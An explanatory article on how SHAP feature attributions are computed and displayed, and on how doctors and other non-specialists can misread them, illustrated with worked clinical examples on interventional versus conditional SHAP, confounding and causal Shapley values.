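# How SHAP Explanations Are Read by Non-Specialists, and Where Averaged SHAP Scores Mislead

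## What a SHAP value measures and how it is shown

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's prediction for one case with the model's average prediction and divides the difference among the inputs. People use it mostly with models that work on tables of data, such as loan or patient records. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) says that Shapley values, the idea from game theory behind SHAP, have become the de facto standard for this kind of data.

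A doctor would most likely see SHAP as a bar chart beside a risk score. Suppose a screen shows that a patient has an 80% predicted risk of dying in hospital. Below the number, a bar labelled "high lactate" (a blood measurement that rises in severe illness) extends 25 percentage points to the right, and a bar labelled "old age" extends 20 points to the right. A bar extending left would mark an input that lowered the prediction. The model's average prediction is 35%, and the chart shows how much of the 45-point difference is assigned to each input. Because the bars describe only the model's prediction, they do not show whether treating the lactate would make the patient safer.

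### The value function and the Shapley formula

Each input to the model is a feature, and each case in the dataset, here one patient, is a row. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a set of reference rows, usually a sample of the data used to train the model. These rows are called the background data, and the average is called the baseline.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses an average to represent what the model would have predicted without a given feature. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. To estimate it, the software keeps the patient's values for the features in S, fills in the rest from the background data, runs the model on each completed row and averages the results. The value of v(S) is the baseline when S is empty and the prediction itself when S contains every feature.

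SHAP values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to judge what a player can expect from a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Any group of players can earn some amount together, and the Shapley value divides the earnings of the whole group among its members. SHAP treats a model's features as the players and its prediction as the earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name and showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form. Shapley's idea had already been used in statistics. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces it back through earlier work on single predictions to studies that divided the fit of a linear regression among its predictors.

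Imagine revealing the patient's features one at a time, in some order, and noting how much v changes when feature i has its turn. The change can depend on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all d features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that excludes feature i. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result, φ<sub>i</sub>, is the SHAP value of feature i for this row.

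SHAP values have an additivity property: the baseline plus all the SHAP values of a row equals the model's prediction for that row. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Three other axioms hold as well:

- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
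- Linearity: if one adds two games together, the values add too, so the SHAP values of a model that averages many decision trees are the averages of the trees' own SHAP values.

Kumar and colleagues call linearity "additivity", which can confuse a reader who moves between papers. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different requirements, which are local accuracy, missingness (a feature absent from the input gets no credit) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its SHAP value must not fall.

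This is the only formula that satisfies all the axioms, and papers often cite this uniqueness as the reason to prefer SHAP. But the proof takes v as given, so the axioms determine how to divide the output but not what "unknown" means for a feature, which someone has to decide first.

### A worked example

Take a model with two yes/no features, old age (A) and high lactate (L). Half of all patients have A, half have L, and the two are independent. The model predicts a risk of 0.1 for patients with neither, 0.2 with A only, 0.3 with L only and 0.8 with both. The four kinds of patient are therefore equally common, and the baseline is the average of their predicted risks, 0.35.

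The prediction to explain is 0.8, for a patient with both old age and high lactate. If only old age is known, lactate is high in half the filled-in rows, so v(A) is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.50. If only high lactate is known, v(L) is the average of 0.3 and 0.8, which is 0.55. The two features can be added in two orders.

If age is revealed first, the expected risk rises from 0.35 to 0.50 and then to 0.80 when lactate is added, so age gets 0.15 and lactate gets 0.30. If lactate is revealed first, the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.55 and then to 0.80, so lactate gets 0.20 and age gets 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives age a SHAP value of 0.20 and lactate a value of 0.25. These sum to 0.45, the difference between the baseline of 0.35 and the prediction of 0.80.

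The same steps give the values for the other patients:

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Old age only | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| High lactate only | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Both | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

A feature can have a large SHAP value even when its own value is normal and looks like the absence of a problem. For the patient whose only risk factor is old age, the normal lactate has the largest SHAP value in the row by magnitude, because it lowers the prediction well below what the model would predict for an old patient.

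Old age also has a SHAP value of 0.10 in one patient and 0.20 in another because its effect on the output depends on lactate. This is called an interaction, and a SHAP chart has no separate bar for it. For the patient with both features, knowing only age accounts for 0.15 of the gap, and knowing only lactate accounts for 0.20. The formula splits the remaining 0.10 equally between them. SHAP's reference page for TreeExplainer, its tool for models built from decision trees, describes an option that computes interactions separately, but the standard charts do not use it.

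Two features needed four values of v. Every further feature doubles the number, so a model with twenty features needs about a million, each an average over many background rows. For most models, exact computation is infeasible, so software approximates the SHAP values. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, works with any model. It evaluates a sample of the possible sets S and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly, given an assumption about how features depend on one another. Deep SHAP approximates SHAP values for neural networks. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, notes that Kernel SHAP can be slow on large datasets, which is one reason Tree SHAP is the usual choice for tabular models.

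### Filling in absent features

In the example, age and lactate were independent, so it made no difference which patient's lactate value the software used. In real patients, features are correlated, and there are two ways to fill in the omitted values.

Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, draws the absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them from rows that resemble the patient in the known features. Suppose half of all patients are still old and half still have high lactate, but 80% of old patients have high lactate and only 20% of younger patients do. When only old age is known, interventional SHAP still fills in high lactate for half the rows, so v(A) stays at 0.50. Conditional SHAP fills it in for 80% of them, so v(A) rises to 0.68. The baseline is now 0.41 under both methods. For the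 patient with both features, interventional SHAP gives age 0.17 and lactate 0.22, while conditional SHAP gives them 0.185 and 0.205. The conditional scores are closer together because they also credit each feature for the information it carries about the other.

In the extreme case, this sharing gives credit to features that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) prove this with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model's output is its first feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second feature always equals the first, and the model ignores it. Under conditional SHAP, revealing the second feature before the first moves the expected output from 1/2 to 0 or 1, because the two are always equal. Revealing it after the first changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the unused feature a SHAP value of plus or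 minus 0.25. Interventional SHAP gives it zero. Conditional SHAP still satisfies the dummy axiom, but only on a technicality, because the axiom covers features that never change v, and the unused feature does change v even though it never changes the model's output.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using data on 25,535 people from a large American health survey. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. When the researchers included it among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some credit, because it correlates with the features in the model, and gave the other features less.

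This shrinking can change the order of the bars in a chart. Kumar and colleagues give a formula for the case where a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose age and lactate are independent again in the two-feature example, and we add a second lactate column that the model ignores. Under conditional SHAP, their formula gives age about 0.217 and each lactate column about 0.117. Age now has the longest bar instead of lactate, although the predictions are the same for every patient. Interventional SHAP keeps the original values and gives the copy zero.

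Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right in principle, because an explanation of a model concerns how its output changes when one changes its inputs. Those inputs are just numbers that anyone can set at will, however they are related in the real world. But setting them at will produces impossible rows. A completed row might pair one patient's height and weight with another patient's body mass index. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output there may be close to arbitrary, yet it is included in the average. Kumar and colleagues describe work by other researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real rows but not on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows but requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which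 is hard, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional SHAP better for explaining the model and conditional SHAP better for learning about the data. They first explained a model of loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order ranked by SHAP. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional order. This is less surprising than it sounds, since for a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what the test measures. In a second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered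 more of those 40 genes because the sparse model had picked single genes out of correlated groups and ignored the others.

The argument continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the value function as "often the most consequential modelling choice" and sets out the same two camps. The interventional version seems the better fit for a doctor looking at one patient's risk score, because the doctor wants to know what went into that score, and a bar from conditional SHAP may stand for a feature the model did not use at all.

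The choice between conditional and interventional SHAP often falls to a default setting, and the finished charts look the same either way. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, so it computes interventional values. TreeExplainer is also interventional if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it handles absent features by weighting each branch of the trees by the number of training rows that went down it. Kumar and colleagues class this variant as conditional, though it cannot credit a feature that appears in none of the trees. Basu's tutorial passes TreeExplainer only the model, which selects this variant under the current default. Users who want conditional SHAP for other kinds of model can use packages such as *shapr* (Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues), which extends Kernel SHAP to account for dependence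 between features.

### The log-odds scale

The bars in the opening example were in percentage points, but many real SHAP plots use other units. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for combining decision trees, the bars are in log-odds by default, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2.

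Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The resulting change in risk depends on the starting risk. One unit raises a risk of 10% to about 23%, a risk of 50% to about 73%, and a risk of 90% to about 96%. So a SHAP value of 1.0 does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and bars of equal length in two patients' charts can represent quite different changes in risk.

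The baseline also changes on the log-odds scale. In the two-feature example, the average of the four log-odds is −0.76, which corresponds to a risk of about 32%, while the average of the four risks is 35%. The patient with both features gets 0.94 for age and 1.21 for lactate. Added to the baseline, these give 1.39, which converts back to 80%. The 1.21 is in log-odds, so reading it as a share of the risk would be a mistake. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities instead, but only in its interventional mode. Random forests from the scikit-learn library output probabilities, so their SHAP values are already on that scale. Two charts shown side by side can therefore use different units, and only the axis label would show the difference.

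### The plots

A waterfall plot explains the prediction for one row. It starts from the baseline at the bottom, and each bar moves the running total up or down until it reaches the prediction at the top. The length of a bar is the size of the SHAP value. Red bars raise the output, blue bars lower it, and grey text beside each name gives the feature's value for that row. The plot has ten lines by default, and the smallest contributions are combined in one of them. For the patient with both features, a red bar for age goes from 0.35 to 0.55, and a red bar for lactate continues to 0.80. The 0.55 is only a running total. The model's expected risk for a patient known only to be old is 0.50, which the plot does not show.

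A force plot puts the same numbers on a single horizontal line, with red and blue arrows that point in opposite directions and meet at the prediction. In an example from *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection*, a paper on Alzheimer's disease, the baseline is 0.4475 and the prediction for the person is 0.26, so the blue arrows total about 0.19 more than the red ones. The length of each arrow is the SHAP value, and the features with the largest values are in the middle, next to the prediction.

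A simple bar plot of one row leaves out the running total and draws every SHAP value from zero. This version is the closest to the doctor's chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built a review screen for fraud analysts that shows the model's score, a SHAP bar chart of this type, and short written reasons generated from the SHAP values.

Other plots show many rows at once. In a beeswarm plot each feature has its own horizontal strip, and each dot on the strip is one row. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, the dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, dots pile up where many rows have similar values, and the colour shows the value of the feature, with red for high and blue for low. A red dot means that the patient's lactate, say, was high, and it may lie on either side of zero, whereas a red bar in a waterfall plot means that the feature raised the prediction. For the two-feature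 model, the lactate strip would have red dots at 0.15 and 0.25 and blue dots at −0.15 and −0.25. Categorical features, such as marital status, have no high or low values, and Basu notes that their dots are typically grey, so a reader cannot see which category raises the output.

A dependence plot, which the software calls a scatter plot, shows a single feature. Each dot is again a row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Unlike a bar, the plot can show a curved relationship. In a bicycle-rental model from SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of university lecture slides, predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 25°C and then fall. Dots with the same feature value can also differ in height. In the two-feature example, patients with high lactate would appear at either 0.15 or 0.25, depending on their age. SHAP's *scatter plot* page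 describes this vertical spread as a sign of interaction and suggests colouring the dots by a second feature to find which one is responsible. With interventional SHAP and an additive model, one whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature, all the dots at a given value would sit at the same height.

The plot most often shown as a ranking of features is also a bar chart, with one bar per feature for the whole dataset. SHAP's *bar plot* page explains that the same command draws both charts. It plots the SHAP values themselves when given one row, and each feature's mean absolute SHAP value (its average size, ignoring sign) when given many. For the two-feature model, the bars would be 0.20 for lactate and 0.15 for age. All the bars point the same way, so lactate's bar would be the same if high lactate lowered the predicted risk by as much as it now raises it.

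## Why a SHAP value is not the effect of changing a feature

The doctor's chart gave high lactate a bar of 25 percentage points. A SHAP value only divides up the credit for a prediction, so the bar means that lactate gets 25 points of the credit for the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average. The doctor could misread it to mean that the model would predict a risk 25 points lower if the lactate were normal, or that the patient's actual risk of death would fall by 25 points if treatment brought the lactate down.

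The questions are easy to confuse, since "high risk because aged 56 or over" has the form of a causal statement. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* that such a statement describes an algorithm, but readers easily mistake it for a description of a process in the real world.

### Changing one input

In the earlier example, the patient with old age and high lactate has a predicted risk of 0.80. Old age has a SHAP value of 0.20, but the model predicts 0.30 for a younger patient with high lactate, so changing age alone lowers the prediction by 0.50. Lactate has a SHAP value of 0.25, but changing it alone lowers the prediction by 0.60.

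Part of the difference comes from the baseline. SHAP values are measured from the average prediction for the background patients, half of whom are old. If old age added 0.50 to everyone's predicted risk, its SHAP value would be +0.25 for old patients and −0.25 for younger ones. The rest comes from the interaction. Old age adds 0.50 to the prediction when lactate is high but only 0.10 when it is normal. For this patient, the Shapley formula puts three quarters of the weight on 0.50 and one quarter on 0.10, which gives 0.40. The baseline halves that to 0.20.

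The effects of the two single changes add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole predicted risk. The SHAP values have to add up to 0.45, so no other way of dividing the credit would have matched those effects.

Comparing a feature's SHAP values between two patients may not give the effect of changing that feature either, because when features interact, changing one input can change every bar in the chart. Among patients with high lactate, the SHAP value of age is +0.20 for the old patient and −0.20 for the younger one. That is a difference of 0.40, but their predictions differ by 0.50. The other 0.10 comes from the lactate bar, which is 0.25 for the old patient and 0.15 for the younger one even though their lactate is the same.

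### Reading a dependence plot as a forecast

A dependence plot can mislead readers about what changing a feature would do, even though it shows many patients at once. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who wants to understand a model of chronic heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value of age is −0.22. The doctor may assume that similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values, which Günther and colleagues call stability. In the dependence plot, most patients around 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor may naturally conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 (extrapolation) and that predicted risk rises with age (monotonicity).

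None of these conclusions has to be true. In one of their plots, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours include people of almost the same age whose SHAP values for age have opposite signs. SHAP values can only be as stable as the model. They add up to the prediction, so they cannot all stay nearly constant across patients whose predictions vary widely.

In another of their plots, the dots rise steadily with age. But when the researchers took one patient from that plot and varied only the age, the predicted risk fell as age rose.

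The two-feature model reproduces this reversal with different numbers. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.1 for patients with neither feature, 0.7 with old age only, 0.5 with high lactate only and 0.4 with both. Age and lactate are still independent, and each feature is present in half of patients. Among patients with high lactate, the SHAP value of age is −0.0375 for younger patients and +0.0375 for old ones. The dots on an age plot therefore rise by 0.075, although the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The difference comes from lactate's SHAP value, which drops from +0.1125 to −0.0625 and which an age plot does not show.

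Something similar probably happened in the heart-disease model. Among the patient's neighbours with exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion), the SHAP value of angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. Since they all had angina, the variation must have come from other features, and Günther and colleagues suggest age could be one of them.

Extrapolation and monotonicity are safe if the model is additive. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, so a change in age moves only the age bar, by exactly as much as it moves the prediction. All the dots lie on one curve, and a doctor can read the effect of a change directly from it. Stability can still fail, because the curve may jump. For example, an additive model could give every 43-year-old a SHAP value of −0.22 and every 44-year-old +0.30. Günther and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect additive models in practice, and a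 doctor can't tell from one patient's bar chart whether the model is additive.

### What SHAP values cannot reveal about a model

For flexible models, no way of reading the bars solves this problem in general. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for any method, including SHAP, that satisfies the linearity axiom and completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. If the model comes from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing, for instance about whether the prediction would go up or down if a feature rose slightly.

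In a model with one feature, the SHAP value equals the prediction minus the baseline, which is the average prediction. Suppose the feature is potassium, which is dangerous when it is too low or too high, and the model predicts a risk of 0.4 for low potassium, 0.1 for normal and 0.4 for high. If the three levels are equally common, the baseline is 0.3, and the SHAP value is +0.1 for both a patient with low potassium and a patient with high potassium. To lower the predicted risk, potassium would have to rise in the first patient and fall in the second. The SHAP value measures how far the prediction is from the average, not how the prediction would change if potassium changed. A doctor would know from medical training which change was needed, but the chart doesn't show it, and the doctor would have to guess for an unfamiliar feature.

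The same difficulty arises with many features, though the argument is more involved. A flexible model's response to a feature can change near one patient without much effect on the averages used to compute the SHAP values. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a reader who knows how far a feature is from its average can calculate the coefficient from its interventional SHAP value.

The theorem shows that SHAP can mislead for some models in a class. It does not show that SHAP misleads about a typical hospital model, and there is much less room for error when a model is nearly additive. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a doctor who wonders what the model would predict for this patient at 53 can change the age to 53 and run the model again.

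Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise SHAP using a definition of relevance taken from logic. They look for sets of features that guarantee the output, meaning that fixing those features at the patient's values keeps the output the same whatever values the others take. A set is irreducible if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

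Suppose a small model predicts a 40% risk for every patient in a specialist unit, whatever their age. Outside the unit, it predicts 30% for younger patients and 70% for older patients. Half of all patients are in the unit, half are older, and the two are independent, so the baseline (the average prediction) is 45%. For a younger patient in the unit, being in the unit guarantees the 40% prediction whatever their age, so the unit is relevant to the prediction and age is irrelevant.

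The SHAP values show the opposite pattern. If the unit is added first, the expected risk falls from 45% to 40%, and adding age then changes nothing. If age is added first, the expected risk falls from 45% to 35%, and adding the unit raises it to 40%. The unit therefore gets −5 points in one order and +5 in the other, which average to zero. Age gets 0 and −10, which average to −5. The chart would have a single bar, for age, even though changing the patient's age would not change the prediction.

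In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the same two researchers argue that the problem comes from the sets of features the formula includes. Every coalition of players makes sense in a game, but in the researchers' view, some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction. In the example, age gets credit only from the order in which the unit is still unknown. The researchers conclude that the whole concept is "fundamentally flawed".

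That conclusion depends on what one wants from an explanation. A defender of SHAP can reply that the patient's youth does lower the expected risk for someone who knows nothing else, and that none of the Shapley axioms guarantees that credit will follow logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the narrower objection that their result depends on using irreducible sets when people might prefer the smallest possible ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers it by proving that any feature that is irrelevant when irreducible sets are used is also irrelevant when the smallest sets are used. It also reports initial experiments in which Shapley values gave misleading rankings for publicly available classifiers, though computing exact values is infeasible for the most complex ones.

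*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes/no variables, but leaves the question of which functions have this problem to later research. Its counterexamples show that a longer bar does not guarantee that the prediction depended more on that feature, though they do not establish how often real charts are wrong in this way.

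### Changing the world

The changes described so far are only to a number given to the model. Doctors usually want to know what would happen to the patient if the feature itself changed, and they can get this wrong even if they understand the model perfectly.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severe patients, and it helps both groups:

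| Patients | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

A developer trains a model whose only input is whether a patient got the drug. Of the patients on the drug, 80% are severe, so their death rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Of those not on it, only 20% are severe, and their death rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The model learns these two rates, which are correct as predictions. Half of all patients get the drug, so the baseline is 25.5%, and the drug has a SHAP value of +7.5 points for every patient who takes it.

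Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the drug and who dies. Changing the model's input from "drug" to "no drug" would lower the predicted risk of death from 33% to 18%, but withholding the drug from those patients would raise their death rate from 33% to 42%. The SHAP value correctly describes how much the drug input contributes to the prediction, and here its sign also matches how the prediction would change, but withholding the drug on that basis would lead to more deaths.

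Several such problems can occur in one model. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew the true causes. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 patients with four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. It predicted well. Its risks were well calibrated, and it gave a patient with the disease a higher risk than one without it about 80% of the time. Three of its features would still have misled anyone who read the SHAP plot causally:

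- Insulin ranked first, although it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no data on diabetes.
- Old age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the true risk. Both old age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were more likely to have the disease.
- Smoking ranked last, although it was a true cause. It worked by raising blood pressure, and the model already knew who had hypertension.

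A doctor who took the top bar as advice might stop a patient's insulin, which would not protect the kidneys and would probably make the patient worse. The surprising result for age described hospital patients correctly, so it was not a sign of a broken model. Carriero and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe patterns in the data a model learned from, and do not explain the disease. The same is true of simple, readable models such as regressions, because the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable.

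Features can also get credit when they have no association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which help a model by removing noise from another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, but normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can predict better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age, so age gets SHAP credit, although knowing only a patient's age would not help a doctor predict the disease.

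In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, a model takes two inputs, a quantity unrelated to the outcome and a measurement equal to the outcome minus that quantity. The best model adds them together and recovers the outcome exactly. If someone enters a different value for the unrelated quantity but leaves the measurement alone, the prediction changes. If the quantity changes in the real world, the measurement shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, so neither the prediction nor the outcome changes. Haufe and colleagues list both interventional and conditional SHAP among the methods that give credit to features like the unrelated quantity.

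Under strict conditions, changing a model's inputs does reveal real causes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in the prediction when one feature switches from 0 to 1 and all the others stay fixed. This is a direct test of the model and not a SHAP value. They prove that the average is non-zero for exactly those features that are direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

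- the data contain every variable that matters;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome;
- the model has learned the true probabilities;
- the statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure.

When some causes are missing from the data, a feature that stands in for a missing cause can also have a non-zero average, and Cheng and colleagues accept it as a suitable substitute. The drug example shows that this may be of little help to a doctor. The drug is both a direct cause of survival and a stand-in for severity, so a non-zero average is correct on both counts. But the average is +15 points, even though the drug reduces deaths.

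### Which SHAP is causal

The obvious remedy is to give the model the patient's severity as well. It then predicts the four death rates in the table, and for any patient, changing the drug input moves the prediction in the right direction. Whether the drug's SHAP value has the right sign still depends on how the software fills in absent features. For a severe patient on the drug, with a predicted risk of 40%, the three versions under dispute give these results:

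| Version of SHAP | Drug | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | −4.0 points | +18.5 points |
| Conditional | +2.75 points | +11.75 points |
| Causal, with severity influencing the drug | −2.5 points | +17.0 points |

Conditional SHAP shows the drug as raising risk, even though the model has learned that the drug lowers it. A patient known only to be taking the drug is probably severely ill, so the expected risk rises from 25.5% to 33%. Interventional SHAP does not use the drug as evidence of severity, so the expected risk falls from 25.5% to 22.5%.

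Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version and defend it as causal in a limited sense. They argue that the numbers entered into the algorithm cause its output, regardless of how the patients' true features affect one another. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x rather than observing that value.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from the healthcare AI research hub CHAI, states that explanation methods explain "the model, not the world". It adds that SHAP scores should not be interpreted causally at all, unlike the results of methods that find features sufficient to cause the model's classification. This conflicts less than it seems with the position of Janzing and colleagues, who are right that each step in the interventional SHAP formula is the average effect of setting an input. The SHAP value averages these steps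 over every possible set of other features, so it need not equal the effect of any change that a doctor could make to the inputs.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the separation between true features and entered numbers. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature and happens to use only the temperature. On two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter, interventional SHAP gives identical explanations. People would find that odd, they argue, because 13°C is warm for winter, and people judge an event against what is normal in its context. Interventional SHAP leaves out everything that a feature does by way of other features, so a gene that acts only through a later symptom would get no credit. Their causal Shapley values keep the Shapley formula but change the value function to

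$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here X<sub>S</sub> stands for the features in S and x<sub>S</sub> for their values in the row. The absent features now respond to the known ones as they would in the real world. Setting the season to winter would lower the temperature, so season gets part of the credit, but setting the temperature would not change the season.

Estimating the effect of changing a feature requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. Heskes and colleagues show that data alone cannot supply this graph. They consider a model that uses only the second of two correlated features, and compare four causal structures that could have produced the same data. The unused feature gets causal credit if it influences the other feature. It gets none if the influence runs only the other way, or if a hidden common cause produces the correlation.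 Interventional SHAP gives the unused feature no credit in any of the four cases, and conditional SHAP gives it the same share in all four. Their own method can work with partial causal knowledge, such as a rough order of the features.

More recent work has tried to make the causal version practical. In *do-SHAP*, which other researchers had proposed earlier, v(S) is the expected outcome when someone sets the features in S to the patient's values. The earlier approach needed a separate formula for each set of features. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train a single causal model of the data and simulate all the changes in it. They also skip redundant sets. If smoking affects the kidneys only through blood pressure, setting both gives the same expected outcome as setting blood pressure alone. Explaining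 one row with 100 variables took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 without any shortcuts. On simulated data, where they knew the right answers, interventional SHAP gave clearly different values from *do-SHAP*. The method needs a full causal graph, and they warn that it is sensitive to mistakes in that graph.

With a causal graph, the drug's causal Shapley value is still +7.5 points in the model that uses only the drug, because that model predicts 33% for anyone on the drug, however they came to take it. *Do-SHAP* can also explain the outcome itself instead of a model's prediction. The drug would then get −3 points, since 22.5% of patients would die if everyone took it, compared with 25.5% now. But this calculation needs data on severity. If severity wasn't recorded, the answer can't be determined from the data, and Parafita and colleagues specify that the procedure should stop with an error.

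### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose a more modest remedy that leaves SHAP as it is and adds an explanation card to the prediction and SHAP values. The system's provider has to work out which conclusions the particular plot supports and write them on the card in plain language, so that the doctor does not need to know the theory.

The example card for the heart-disease model covers a small region around the patient, defined by the 50 most similar patients. For each feature, it shows a dependence plot of the patients in that region, with a curve through the dots that estimates the feature's effect on the prediction. The software also varies the age of each patient in the region while keeping the other inputs fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes.

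If the dotted lines are close to the curve, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how the prediction would change with age. If they are far from it, the plot does not reflect how the prediction behaves. The lines are very far from the curve on the age plot that rose while the patient's own prediction fell. Günther and colleagues stress that a card cannot make every explanation meaningful, and that its main purpose is to show when the plot is no use.

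The small region matters because a model with strong interactions overall may be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this. If each feature's SHAP value varies little among patients in the region with the same value of that feature, an additive model can approximate the original one there. When this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features, the mean squared error of the approximation is at most d²ε. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, and with ten features the bound is already 100ε.

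The dotted lines come from rerunning the model with different inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, not from SHAP. The card is therefore a sound guide to changes in the prediction, but it does not protect against confounding. A card for the drug-only model would look perfect, because a model with one feature is always additive and the dotted lines would lie exactly on the curve. It would correctly show the doctor that the prediction falls by 15 points without the drug. Günther and colleagues limit their example to a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction, and note that reading real-world causes into SHAP values is a separate misinterpretation.

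Günther and colleagues also suggest that cards could help providers meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which require that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. They have not tested the cards on users, so it is unclear whether doctors would understand them. They leave it to future studies to examine how people interpret explanations and whether cards reduce the errors. They found the SHAP card harder to simplify than their other example, which tells a rejected loan applicant how much to save and which other changes would make that advice invalid.

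## What averaging SHAP values over many rows keeps and loses

Feature rankings in medical papers and company dashboards usually come from one short calculation. The software computes SHAP values for every row in a dataset, drops the plus and minus signs, and averages the sizes for each feature:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of rows, φ<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the SHAP value of feature i in row k, and I<sub>i</sub> is the feature's mean absolute SHAP. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) notes that the common way to report SHAP for a whole model is still a ranking by size, which omits the direction of each effect and the uncertainty of the scores.

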